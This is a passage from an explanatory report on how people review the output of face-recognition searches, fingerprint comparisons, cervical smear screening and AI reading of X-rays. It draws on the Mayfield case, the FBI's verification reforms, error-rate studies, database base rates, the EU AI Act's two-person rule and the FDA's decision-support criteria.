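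The ten versions shared a design and training photos, everyone in the test was a Black man, and the database held fewer than 13,000 people. Agreement could be less reliable in a police database of 19 million, which has many more lookalikes.

### Picking from a list

Even when a shortlist includes the right person, a reviewer still has to pick him out. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) with staff of the Australian Passport Office, who use face search to catch people applying under a false name. Participants saw an applicant's photo and eight similar faces that commercial software had found among more than a million passport photos. Half the time, one of the eight was an earlier photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to choose a face or say that none matched.

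Passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work got 48% right, about the same as untrained students and members of the public. Years in the job made no difference. Someone who answered "none of these" every time would have scored 50% without identifying anyone. Seven specialist examiners got 69% right. When the applicant was on the list, they chose the wrong face much less often than the others, but they were just as likely to say that nobody matched.

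Giving shortlists to specialists should therefore reduce wrong picks, but it may do little to reduce missed matches. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from only seven examiners. The lists were also hard, with the two photos of an adult taken nearly ten years apart on average.

The test was easier than the job in one respect, because half the lists contained a true match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and the officers check about 60 lists a day, so a true match would turn up at work at most about once every seven working days. People tend to miss more of what they rarely see, so the real miss rate could be higher. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into the daily work to find out.

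They also shuffled the eight faces, so their results don't show whether people favour the one at the top. They cite a study by Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012), which found that a candidate's position on the computer's list biased fingerprint examiners. An agency can remove this influence by shuffling the candidates and hiding the scores, but a reviewer who runs out of time may then never reach the most likely face.

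### Lists built to contain the answer

Unlike a fixed-length list, a list made by conformal prediction (described under "Hard cases") is longer when the software's prediction is less certain. The method sets the length so that the right answer is on the list at a preset rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered trial in which people were more accurate with these lists, called prediction sets, than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

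A shortlist can be only slightly more helpful than a single suggestion. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 599 people labelled photos with different kinds of help. They were right 41% of the time unaided, 63% with one suggestion, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set.

People often chose a wrong label when the right one was on their list. On ordinary photos, when people with a prediction set got the label wrong, the set contained the right one 60% of the time. When people with ten suggestions got it wrong, the right label was among the ten 80% of the time. People also seemed to do worse with longer sets. On hard but undistorted photos, they were right 74% of the time with the shorter sets and 53% with the longer ones. However, the longer sets came with photos that were harder for the software, and these may have been harder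 for people too.

Longer lists were most useful where the software was unreliable. For one group of hard, distorted photos, people were right 24% of the time unaided, 17% with a single suggestion and 45% with a prediction set. For another group, where the sets averaged 91 labels, people did just as well without help.

Some systems go further and stop people from choosing anything that isn't on the list. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game. Software greyed out some of the burning tiles, and players had to choose from the rest. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than those without it and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone, even though the AI was much better than unaided players.

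This worked without a "none of these" button because there was always a fire worth fighting. In a face search, the same rule would force an officer to name an innocent man from each of the 43 lists that don't include the person sought. Restricting the choice makes sense for a list of next steps if at least one is always acceptable, but it is dangerous for a list of suspects, who may all be innocent.

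A vendor's promise that the list contains the right answer 95% of the time also needs checking. The rate is only an average, as the one-entry sets under "Hard cases" showed. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a set doesn't show which of its entries are more likely. The actual average can also differ from the promised rate if the vendor tuned the software on too few cases, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage clinicians to tune on too few. By the standard formula, a hospital that tunes a 95% list on 19 past cases has a 13.5% chance of getting lists that contain the right answer less than 90% of the time.

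Which right answers a shortlist misses matters as much as how many it misses. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) compared several ways of building prediction sets from COVID-19 data. All of them included the right answer in 94% to 96% of cases, but the rate of severe errors in the resulting medical action ranged from 0.56% to 5.1%. The method with the lowest rate produced sets averaging 1.5 entries instead of about one, and its total modelled loss was almost four times that of the method with the highest rate of severe errors. These results were calculated, with no doctors choosing from the lists.

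Buyers may also want shortlists to include the right answer at the same rate for every group of people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that equalizing this rate widened the gaps between groups in how much the lists helped. To equalize it, the software has to give longer lists to groups it handles badly, and people do worse with longer lists. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal list lengths instead, but the right answer will then be missing more often for the harder group. An organization should therefore measure both what the software leaves out and what its own staff overlook.

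### The cervical smear rule

Laboratories that read cervical smears have a long-standing system for reviewing negative results. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to examine cells, searches each slide for abnormal ones. Under *Standard: Cytology*, the US federal regulation for these laboratories (42 CFR 493.1274), the next step depends on what the technician reports:

- If the slide looks reactive or abnormal, a senior reviewer must confirm it and sign the report. This applies to every such slide.
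- If the slide looks negative, it may go out without a second look, but the laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of negative cases before reporting them. It selects them at random and has to include patients at above-average risk.
- If the slide isn't good enough to read, the laboratory must report it as unsatisfactory.

The field, staff and microscope are the same in all three cases, so this is an unusually clear example of sorting by kind of claim. False alarms get all the attention, which can seem backwards because a missed cancer is usually worse.

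This is partly because there are so many negatives. Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 slides and flags 800, of which 120 are false alarms. It calls the other 9,200 negative, but 50 of them are abnormal. The New York State Department of Health's *Crosswalk of adopted revisions to Cytopathology Standards* (2016) sets a limit of 80 cervical slides per reader per day. At that rate, one reader would need 10 working days to re-read the flagged slides and 115 to re-read the negatives. Even a perfect reader would correct 12 false alarms a day among the flagged slides but find less than one missed abnormality every two days among the negatives.

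On those numbers, a day spent on the negatives prevents as much harm as a day spent on the flagged slides only if a miss is about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. That could well be true of a missed cancer, but some of the 50 would be mild changes. The comparison also makes reviewing negatives look more productive than it is, because a reviewer confirming a flagged slide can often go straight to the suspicious cells, while one re-reading a negative has to search the whole slide.

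Re-reading 10% of negatives protects few patients. The laboratory in the example would re-read 920 negatives, which would include about five of the 50 misread slides. If the second reader catches 70% of errors, three or four patients would get a corrected result, or roughly 7% of those whose slides were misread.

Rechecking slides does more to measure the performance of the laboratory and its staff. Under the regulation, the results help set a limit on how many slides each technician may read, which the laboratory must reassess at least every six months. Laboratories are supposed to keep technicians from knowing which slides will be rechecked, since they might otherwise read those more carefully. The New York State Department of Health (2016) requires the 10% recheck for each technician, which stops a laboratory from doing most of its checks on its best readers.

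Even so, the sample can pick up only large differences between people. If a technician reads 5,000 negatives a year and misreads 25 of them, the laboratory would expect to find about two of these errors. It would expect to find three or four for a colleague who misreads negatives twice as often, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. "Testing whether the reviews catch errors" explains how large a sample has to be.

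Re-reading slides from higher-risk patients finds more errors, if the laboratory knows who those patients are. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,200 negatives come from such patients and include half of the misread slides. If all 920 re-readings went to this group, the second reader would find about 16 errors instead of three or four. But the laboratory would learn nothing about its error rate on everyone else. To find more errors and still estimate the overall error rate, it can draw one sample at random and another by risk, and keep the two counts separate.

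The regulation also requires that when a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change), the laboratory re-read all her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has. This is an efficient way to find errors because it starts with patients known to have disease. But it comes too late to catch their disease early, and it can't reach patients who never came back. Whoever re-reads the slides also knows the later diagnosis, and may see warning signs that few people would have noticed at the time.

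### When software signs off the negatives

Machines have been clearing some smears for about two decades. New York's 2005 guidance covered FocalPoint, a device that screened slides first and classed some as needing "no further review".

The federal 10% rule doesn't clearly cover those slides. It refers to cases that qualified people have read as negative, and it requires laboratories using automated devices to follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable requirements. An organization that wrote its review rules before it had AI may have the same gap. If its policy calls for a check of "10% of each reader's negatives", someone needs to decide whether the software counts as a reader.

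In radiology, the equivalent is software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Each "normal" report makes many negative claims, such as no fracture, no nodule and no collapsed lung. If the software looks for 20 findings and misses each one on 1 in 2,000 of the X-rays it reports as normal, up to 1% of those X-rays contain a missed finding.

A hospital can lower that rate by letting the software sign off only the clearest cases, though this saves less work. Suppose that out of 10,000 X-rays, a strict setting signs off 1,500 and misses three findings, while a looser one signs off 4,000 and misses 40. The looser setting misses one finding per 100 X-rays it signs off, but the 2,500 X-rays it adds bring 37 extra misses, or about one in 68. If a radiologist needs three minutes per X-ray, the hospital is accepting another missed finding for about every three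 and a half hours of work it saves. These numbers are invented, but a hospital can do the same calculation with its own, and it should judge a looser setting by the misses and time savings that the extra cases add.

It also has to subtract what a radiologist would have missed on the same X-rays. A fair trial would have the AI system and a radiologist each read all the X-rays, then follow up the patients and count the findings that only one of the two missed.

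Software errors are also likely to repeat. Software that can't recognise a certain kind of nodule will miss it every time, whereas a tired radiologist misses different things on different days. If this happens on one signed-off X-ray in 2,000, a 10% sample of 4,000 X-rays has only about a one in five chance of including an example, and a reviewer who found one could easily put it down to bad luck. Checking the earlier X-rays of patients who were later diagnosed would bring the cases together and make the pattern much easier to see.

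### Fingerprint exclusions

When fingerprint examiners report an exclusion, they are claiming that two prints did not come from the same source, such as a particular finger. This is a stronger claim than "no match", and it can help to clear a suspect. *Factors associated with latent fingerprint exclusion determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2017) reports on two studies of practising examiners. In the larger study, 169 examiners each received 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-finger pairs they compared, and the rate in the other study was 5.5%. Examiners rarely made the opposite mistake of matching prints from different people.

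The share of exclusions that are wrong depends on how often the comparison involves the right finger, so it differs from the 7.5%. Examiners in that study also excluded 79.2% of the pairs that came from different fingers. At those rates, about one exclusion in 12 is wrong if half of all comparisons involve the right finger, and about one in 100 if only one comparison in ten does. An exclusion is therefore least reliable when there was already good reason to suspect the person, which may also be when it matters most.

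The rules seem to be part of the problem. Until around 2000, an examiner who didn't identify a print could report a "non-identification". The profession's guidelines then split this into "exclusion" and "inconclusive". But in the survey that accompanied the larger study, about half of the examiners said their agency forbade or discouraged "inconclusive" when both prints were usable and had a large area in common. Some examiners also knew that nobody would verify an exclusion. Ulery and colleagues suggest that this combination may explain some of the errors. Identifications tend to be checked more, as "Checking a definite identification" describes.

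A laboratory couldn't solve this by retraining a few people, because the errors were spread widely across examiners and prints. The errors are also hard to review afterwards, because the features that examiners marked in the second study often gave little idea of why they had excluded a print. Three agencies in Arizona now allow an exclusion only if the examiner finds a fixed reference point in both prints, along with differences in both the overall pattern and the finer ridge detail. A second examiner can then check whether the first compared the right areas.

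Checking every exclusion this way would waste a lot of time. Ulery and colleagues note that in most casework an exclusion has the same effect as an inconclusive result, since a person can touch an object without leaving a print. They give the exception of a print on a knife handle, where excluding the suspect suggests that someone else held the knife.

### When to search again, widen the list or sample the negatives

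A review scheme can apply the following steps in order, starting with the cheapest.

Someone should first check whether the photo, slide or scan was good enough for the search to find anything. If it wasn't, the output should be "unable to tell", as the smear rule requires for unsatisfactory slides. A face search on a 14-pixel image can't support a negative result, however many times an officer runs it.

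**A second search** is worthwhile when a lot depends on the negative result, such as clearing a suspect, closing a case or sending a patient home, or when the first search had a poor chance of success. Suppose a second search would find half of the people the first one missed, and each find is worth $2,000. In the earlier example, the second search would be worth up to $70 after a good photo and up to $375 after a bad one. It needs to differ from the first in some way, such as the image, software or database, because the same photo in the same system will usually give the same result. For a scan or a smear, the difference can be a second reader who doesn't know the first result.

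Old searches that found nobody are also worth keeping. NIST pointed out in 2019 that software had improved so much that such searches might now succeed. But an officer who keeps lowering the threshold until a face appears will eventually find a lookalike, so a match found after several tries is still only a lead, and the record should show every attempt.

**Widening the list** makes sense when tests show that the right answer is often just below the cut-off. With good mugshots it rarely is. One of the best algorithms in NIST's 2019 report failed to put the right person first in 0.12% of searches, and failed to put them in the top 50 in 0.09%. Showing 50 faces instead of one would have found three more people in 10,000 searches, but reviewers would have had up to 490,000 extra faces to look at. Blurred stills may well be different. An agency can find out by searching for people it knows are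 in the database, using photos as bad as the ones its officers submit, and noting where those people appear in the results. Past casework is a poor guide because it doesn't include matches further down the list than officers looked.

A doctor can help widen a list of possible diagnoses. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a set-up in which the person proposes candidates first. The software must then usually keep the right answer if the person proposed it and add it if they didn't. A doctor who has written down three diagnoses before seeing the software's list will also notice if one of them is missing from it. This method won't work for identifying a stranger's face among 19 million.

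The organization should sample the remaining negatives, including those no person has read. Part of the sample should be random, to show how often negatives are wrong, and part should come from the negatives most likely to be wrong. The second reader shouldn't know which cases the first reader or the software called negative, so the batch needs some known positives mixed in. The organization should record results separately for each reader and each version of the software. When a missed case is found later, it should re-read the earlier negatives of the person who missed it, then look for the same mistake in other people's.

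## Checking a definite identification

A reviewer who checks a definite identification starts from an answer that another person or a piece of software has already reached. Fingerprint laboratories have long experience of this, since their examiners often work from candidates that a computer has picked from a large database, as police do in a face search.

### How examiners compare fingerprints

A latent print is the mark a finger leaves at a crime scene. It is often smudged and usually shows only part of the finger. Examiners compare it with known prints, which police and other agencies record under controlled conditions. The standard method is called ACE-V, after its four steps. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), from the watchdog of the US Justice Department, describes how the FBI applies it:

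1. Analysis: the examiner studies the latent print alone, noting the overall pattern, the places where ridges end or split, and sometimes details as small as pores. The examiner then decides whether the print is good enough to use.
2. Comparison: the examiner puts the latent print beside a known print and checks whether the features agree.
3. Evaluation: the examiner concludes that the prints came from the same source (identification), that they didn't (exclusion), or that it isn't possible to tell (inconclusive).
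4. Verification: another qualified examiner repeats the first three steps.

The FBI sets no minimum number of matching features for a fingerprint identification, and an examiner needs fewer when the latent print is clearer. FBI examiners used to testify that they were "100% certain", but by 2011 they said instead that they wouldn't expect to see so much agreement between prints from different people. An identification is therefore a judgement, and other information can influence it.

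An FBI examiner must finish and record the analysis of a latent print before looking at any known print, because a clear known print can suggest features in a smudged one. An examiner who notices something new later must mark it on a second photograph, so that reviewers can see what the examiner found unprompted. *The Inspector General's Follow-up Report on the FBI Latent Fingerprint Unit* (2011), a blog post, points out that examiners can still go back to the latent print as often as they like. Going back may reveal real detail, but the post recommends more scepticism about features found only then.

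Recording the analysis first is slow, and the work is wasted when a database search turns up no promising candidate. The inspector general had suggested that the examiner glance through the candidates first and write up the latent print only if one looked promising. The FBI instead required the record every time, which is safer because an examiner who has glanced at a promising candidate has already seen the features that might bias the analysis.

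The same order would suit other definite identifications. An officer could write down the visible features of a face in a CCTV still before opening the photo the software chose, and a radiologist could record a reading before opening the AI's diagnosis.

### Which conclusions get a second examiner

Laboratories disagree about what to verify. In 2011, the FBI required a second examiner for every identification but generally left it optional for exclusions and inconclusive results. The North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025) requires verification of all three conclusions and of the initial decision on whether a print is usable. ASB, a US body that writes forensic standards, published *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* in 2022. Its 2023 draft addendum recommends verifying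 every decision, or at a minimum identifications, exclusions, and inconclusive results that show similarities.

The FBI's policy of matching reviews to the kind of claim saves a lot of work. If a laboratory makes 1,000 comparisons and reports 150 identifications, verifying only the identifications takes 150 repeat examinations instead of 1,000. But wrong exclusions get through, as "Checking shortlists and 'nothing found' results" explains.

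If a laboratory verifies only identifications, every verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion as soon as the case arrives. The inspector general noted that this could encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects to find. Hiding the paperwork doesn't help, so the laboratory has to send other conclusions for verification too, possibly many. If it mixes 50 exclusions in with 150 identifications, a verifier who always guesses "identification" will still be right three times out of four. It would take 150 exclusions to reduce that to half the time.

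Any scheme that selects results for review by the kind of claim the AI made also reveals that kind to the reviewer. If a hospital sends scans to a second radiologist only when the AI has found a tumour, that radiologist knows what the AI found. To make the review blind, the hospital also has to send some scans that the AI called clear.

### When the second examiner shouldn't know the answer

Blind verification is the fingerprint laboratories' form of blind review. *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination*, a US draft, defines it so that the second examiner also doesn't know which features the first one relied on. In the alternative, open verification, the second examiner has some of this information.

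Blind verification takes more organizing, so laboratories tend to reserve it for certain cases. SWGFAST's *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations (Latent/Tenprint)* (2011) lists which ones. SWGFAST was the US working group that set guidelines for fingerprint examiners. Its standard leaves each agency to decide whether to use blind verification at all, but an agency that does must use it when:

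- the examiner had strong contextual information about the case
- the comparison was complex, for example because the print was badly distorted or had few clear features, especially if the identification came from a low-quality database search
- examiners disagreed

The standard also suggests blind verification when:

- the examiner and the verifier have very different levels of experience
- the print comes from a highly incriminating place, such as the trigger of a murder weapon
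- a single print produces the only conclusion about a person in the case
- it is unclear which part of the hand or foot left the print
- the examiner sees some other reason for it
- the case comes up in a random quality check, such as 10% of cases or 25 a year for each examiner

Most of these fit the rule in "How much review a claim is worth". A distorted print is more likely to lead to an error, and an error about a print on a trigger does more harm. A junior verifier who knows that a senior colleague made the identification may be reluctant to reject it, which makes errors less likely to be caught. The single print matters because no other laboratory result would contradict a mistake about it. If five prints from a burglary all match one man, an error about one of them changes little.

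These conditions would also work for AI outputs, with small changes. A face match from a blurred still is a complex comparison, and a match that is the only evidence against someone is like the single print. SWGFAST gave no error rates for the situations on its list, so an organization would have to find out which of them predict mistakes.

### The Mayfield case

The best-known failure of fingerprint verification began with a database search. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to other countries through Interpol. An FBI examiner marked seven features on the print and searched a database of more than 47 million people. A print from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, ranked fourth on one of the resulting lists, which had 20 candidates.

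The examiner decided that the print matched one of the candidates on the list, and as many as ten features did line up in position. But the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who wasn't in the database, so every candidate was wrong. The same ten features later helped the FBI identify Daoud.

After finding this much agreement, the examiner began to see similarities that weren't there. The blog post quotes the inspector general's finding that the examiner changed his interpretation of five of his original seven features after viewing Mayfield's print. The upper left part of the latent print didn't match at all, and he attributed the mismatch to a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person. Each explanation for a difference was plausible by itself, but the identification depended on too many of them.

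Three more people then agreed with him. The official verifier was a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience. A unit chief looked over their work and agreed, but later admitted that his high regard for the two men had biased him. After the arrest, a court appointed an outside expert, who reached the same conclusion.

Two other FBI examiners had looked at the prints informally in March, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other was worried about the upper left part, but he returned the prints without studying them fully and may only have mentioned his concerns in passing. The laboratory recorded the formal agreement but had no procedure for recording doubts like these.

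The Spanish police laboratory also warned the FBI, reporting on 13 April that Mayfield's prints didn't match. The FBI examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. Since making the identification, they had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, and the inspector general concluded that this probably made them slower to reconsider. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks. Spanish police identified Daoud on 19 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification five days later.

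Several members of an international panel thought that knowing the first conclusion had tainted the verifiers' work. The inspector general found too little evidence to say so, because the official verifier had left no notes and declined an interview, and the outside expert had made the same mistake without pressure from FBI colleagues. The expert's mistake is relevant to the question of pressure, but it is weak evidence about blind verification, because the court had asked him to review the FBI's identification and he therefore knew the answer too. Nobody made a blind comparison, so the case can't show whether one would have caught the error.

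Better evidence of a weakness in the FBI's routine work came from the unit chief. He told investigators that he hadn't had to resolve any disagreements between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. This could mean that the examiners were extremely careful because they expected someone to check their work, or that the checks weren't catching much.

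### What the FBI changed

By 2011, the FBI had made the analysis a separate, recorded step. Examiners also needed physical evidence, such as misaligned ridges, to claim that distortion explained a difference between two prints. Examiners could no longer choose their own verifier. A supervisor chose one, who had to record a full examination on unmarked photographs.

The FBI also introduced blind verification for "single conclusions", cases with a conclusion about only one print. Examiners verify a single identification both openly and blindly. Single exclusions and inconclusive results also go to blind verifiers. The inspector general called sending these "counterintuitive", because a false identification is the main danger, but it stops blind verifiers from assuming that every case they receive is an identification.

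Other precautions keep clues out of the package. The blind verifier comes from a different team, so they are less likely to have overheard a discussion of the case. They receive ordinary photographs instead of screen images from the search, which would show that the computer had suggested the candidate. The examiners the inspector general interviewed said they couldn't guess the original conclusion. A laboratory could easily test this by asking its blind verifiers to guess and comparing their accuracy with chance.

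The inspector general had wanted the FBI to slip decoys, pairs of prints that don't match, into a small share of all verifications. The FBI tried to make some but found it difficult and time-consuming, because the two prints have to look very similar or the verifier can reject the pair at a glance.

The results look good, but some errors could have gone unnoticed. The FBI told the inspector general that it had issued no latent print report with a known error since 2004. It also re-examined old cases in which a database search had led to an identification from a single print, and found no false identifications. A false identification usually stays hidden unless someone finds the real source. The Mayfield error was discovered because another country's police were working on the same print.

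### How often examiners are wrong

The 7.5% rate of wrong exclusions came from the first large test of US examiners' accuracy, which Ulery and colleagues published in 2011. The same examiners wrongly identified only 0.1% of the pairs from different fingers. The FBI has since replaced its search system with Next Generation Identification, which is larger and more capable. This could make wrong identifications more likely, because a better search of a bigger database also finds closer lookalikes.

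*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 156 practising examiners and pairs of prints found through the new system. According to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026), each examiner was assigned 100 pairs from a pool of 300. In 20 of the 100 pairs, both prints came from the same finger, and in the other 80 they came from different fingers. The examiners didn't know these proportions, and they couldn't skip a pair or change the order.

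| Examiner's response | Same finger (2,830 responses) | Different fingers (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. They suggest that agencies' precautions for database searches may be working. The 0.2% rate corresponds to about 23 false identifications, and one examiner made most of them. The other 155 examiners had an average rate below 0.1%, so the group's rate is a poor guide to almost any individual examiner's rate. A laboratory would learn more from each examiner's own record.

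A false identification rate of 0.2% per comparison can add up over a list of candidates. If an examiner compares a latent print with 20 wrong candidates at that rate, the chance of a false identification is about 4%. Suppose half of all lists contain the right finger and examiners identify it 62.6% of the time. Out of 100 lists, they would make about 31 correct identifications and 4 false ones, so about one identification in nine would be wrong, compared with about one in 80 in the test. The figure for casework is probably lower than one in nine, because candidates further down a list tend to look less similar and one examiner raised the average in the test. Even so, an identification from a long list needs more checking than the error rate for one comparison suggests.

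### How often a second examiner catches the error

In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, an average of about 47 examiners responded to each pair, so the study also shows what would happen if a colleague repeated the comparison without knowing the first result. No examiner repeated another's false identification, but 15% of wrong exclusions were reproduced.

 Different examiners tend to make different false identifications, while some same-finger pairs mislead several people.

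An earlier study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated that blind verification would contradict 81% of wrong exclusions. The rate was this high partly because some examiners made far more of these errors than others, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be less error-prone than the examiner who had made the mistake.

*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested verification more directly. In the main part of the study, examiners compared each of 80 latent prints with the finger and palm prints of three people. They made 42 false identifications, a rate of 3.0%, though many looked like clerical errors. The researchers sent 17 of the 42 to other examiners for verification, and none of the verifiers agreed with the false identifications.

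Verifiers caught all 17 false identifications, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that verification catches everything. If they missed 16% of false identifications on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of catching 17 in a row. Clerical slips are also easier to catch than a close lookalike such as Mayfield's print.

Other verifiers saw two earlier conclusions before they started. They rejected 96.5% of the false identifications they received and confirmed 73.0% of the correct ones, compared with 94.2% of correct ones confirmed in the ordinary verifications. The two conditions used different prints, so the gap may have little to do with seeing the earlier conclusions.

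| Study | Wrong identifications caught | Wrong exclusions caught |
|---|---|---|
| *Repeatability and Reproducibility* | – | 81% (estimate) |
| Pacheco and colleagues, ordinary verification | 17 of 17 | – |
| Pacheco and colleagues, two earlier conclusions shown | 96.5% | – |
| Hicklin and colleagues | All | 85% |

These results support having a second examiner, but they don't establish how much it helps to keep that examiner blind to the first one's conclusion. In September 2025, OSAC (2025), the US organization that drafts forensic science standards, still listed blind verification as a subject that needed research. It named one study comparing blind and open verification, which dated from 2021 and remained unpublished. The case for blind verification in fingerprint work therefore rests mostly on evidence about bias in general and on cases like Mayfield's.

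Verifiers also fail to confirm some correct identifications. At the 94.2% rate, 1,000 correct identifications would produce 58 disagreements or inconclusive results, each of which needs more work. At that rate, the thousands of identifications the FBI unit made before 2004 should have produced well over a hundred disagreements, yet none reached the unit chief. Easier prints could explain some of the difference. So could the old rules, which let a supervisor replace a verifier who declined to confirm an identification, without keeping a record.

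### Why large databases return wrong names

Suppose police search a database of one million faces, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. There is a 50% chance that the person they want is in the database, and when that person is there, the software finds them 90% of the time. Out of 100 searches, 45 return the right person (100 × 0.5 × 0.9). But each search compares about a million strangers, so it returns one wrong match on average. The 100 searches therefore produce 45 right matches and about 100 wrong ones, so only 31% of the matches are right.

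The same software does much better with a smaller database:

| Faces in the database | Right matches per 100 searches | Wrong matches per 100 searches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 1 million | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 19 million | 45 | 1,900 | 2% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same one-in-a-million error rate in all four cases. A buyer needs to multiply that rate by the number of faces in the database.

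Even when a search in the million-face example returns exactly one name, that name would be right only 45% of the time. The person's chance of being in the database also matters. If that chance is 10% instead of 50%, only 8% of all matches from the million-face database are right, compared with 90% of those from the 10,000-face database.

A higher threshold makes a match more likely to be right, but the software then misses more of the people who are in the database. Suppose it cuts wrong matches to one in 100 million comparisons and raises the miss rate from 10% to 25%. With a million faces in the database, 97% of matches would then be right.

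A close resemblance is also weaker evidence when it comes from searching a large database. If detectives already suspect a man because of other evidence, and his fingerprint then closely resembles the one from the scene, that would be a remarkable coincidence if he were innocent. But if a computer has searched the prints of 47 million people for the closest ones, a close resemblance should be expected even if the right person is not among them. A reviewer therefore needs to know that a name came from a search, or at least apply a stricter standard. The FBI hides this from its blind verifiers so that they won't trust the computer's choice. A laboratory can keep its verifiers blind and still allow for coincidental resemblances by using the stricter standard for all blind verifications.

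The rules for these searches are still changing. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* came out as a draft in August 2026.

### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a minimum level of review for remote biometric identification, such as searching a face database for a suspect seen on CCTV. The organization using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

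The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police are among the main users of these systems, so the rule's practical effect depends heavily on how many countries use this exception. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other requirements for listed high-risk uses.

The Act doesn't require either person to check the match blind. Its preamble says that one of them can be the system's operator, and that automatic log entries may be enough to record the separate checks. An organization could plausibly comply by having two trained people look in turn at the same name and score on the same screen and click "confirm".

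The blog post on the FBI review compares open verification to solving a maths problem after someone has told you the answer. You may do all the work yourself, which is better than copying out a full solution, but your check isn't truly independent. In the two-click version, both people have also seen the software's answer, so even the first check is open.

The million-face example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of right matches and rejects 90% of wrong ones:

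| Checks on the matches from 100 searches | Right matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Share of accepted matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 43 | 10 | 81% |
| Two, and the second always agrees with the first | 43 | 10 | 81% |
| Two, and the second catches half of the remaining errors | 41 | 5 | 89% |
| Two with fully independent errors | 41 | 1 | 98% |

A second reviewer who always agrees with the first catches no additional errors. Even with blind review, the two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the ten wrong matches that the first reviewer accepts are probably the closest lookalikes, and the second reviewer will tend to accept them too. The third row may be more realistic, though its catch rate is a guess.

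Blind review can be easier to arrange for faces than for fingerprints. The FBI struggled to make convincing decoys, but a face search supplies them automatically because its candidate list is full of lookalikes, and at most one person on it can be the right one. A coordinator could give the second reviewer the CCTV still and six of the candidates in random order, without scores, and allow "none of these" as an answer. A reviewer guessing among the six faces would choose the software's pick one time in six, compared with half the time on a yes/no screen. Some packages should leave out the software's pick so that reviewers don't assume one of the faces must be right.

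Two blind reviewers still look at the same image, and a bad image can mislead both. Only different evidence can fix that, such as a second camera, phone records or an alibi. In the Madrid case, the bag of detonators had another usable fingerprint on it, which the FBI had already established wasn't Mayfield's. Several people could have handled the bag, so this didn't rule him out, but it was a reason for caution that another look at the first print couldn't have provided. "When a lead is treated as a finding" describes recent arrests in which police skipped this kind of check.

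An organization also has to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. At the FBI, the two examiners first exchange notes and try to reach agreement, and the dispute moves up through management if they can't. The inspector general had recommended giving the case to new examiners instead, because one person might talk the other into agreeing. The FBI kept the discussions but now records each dispute and requires blind verification of any identification that results from one. A police force that can't spare a third reviewer can treat the disputed name as a lead and look for other evidence before making an arrest.

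## Checking a recommendation

A recommendation can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. Suppose software correctly identifies a patient's cancer and recommends the drug with the longest average survival. If the patient would prefer a shorter time at home to a longer time in hospital, the advice is bad, and rechecking the scan won't reveal that. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, points out that any system that recommends a course of action must presuppose value judgements. Software that only describes the patient's condition leaves more of those judgements to the doctor, although a description can also favour some goals over others.

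The reviewer has to check both the facts and whether the advice follows from them. US rules on medical software depend partly on whether a doctor can check both.

### The four US criteria

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can require a review before a company sells it. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the Act's four criteria. The software has to meet all of them:

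1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or sensor, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
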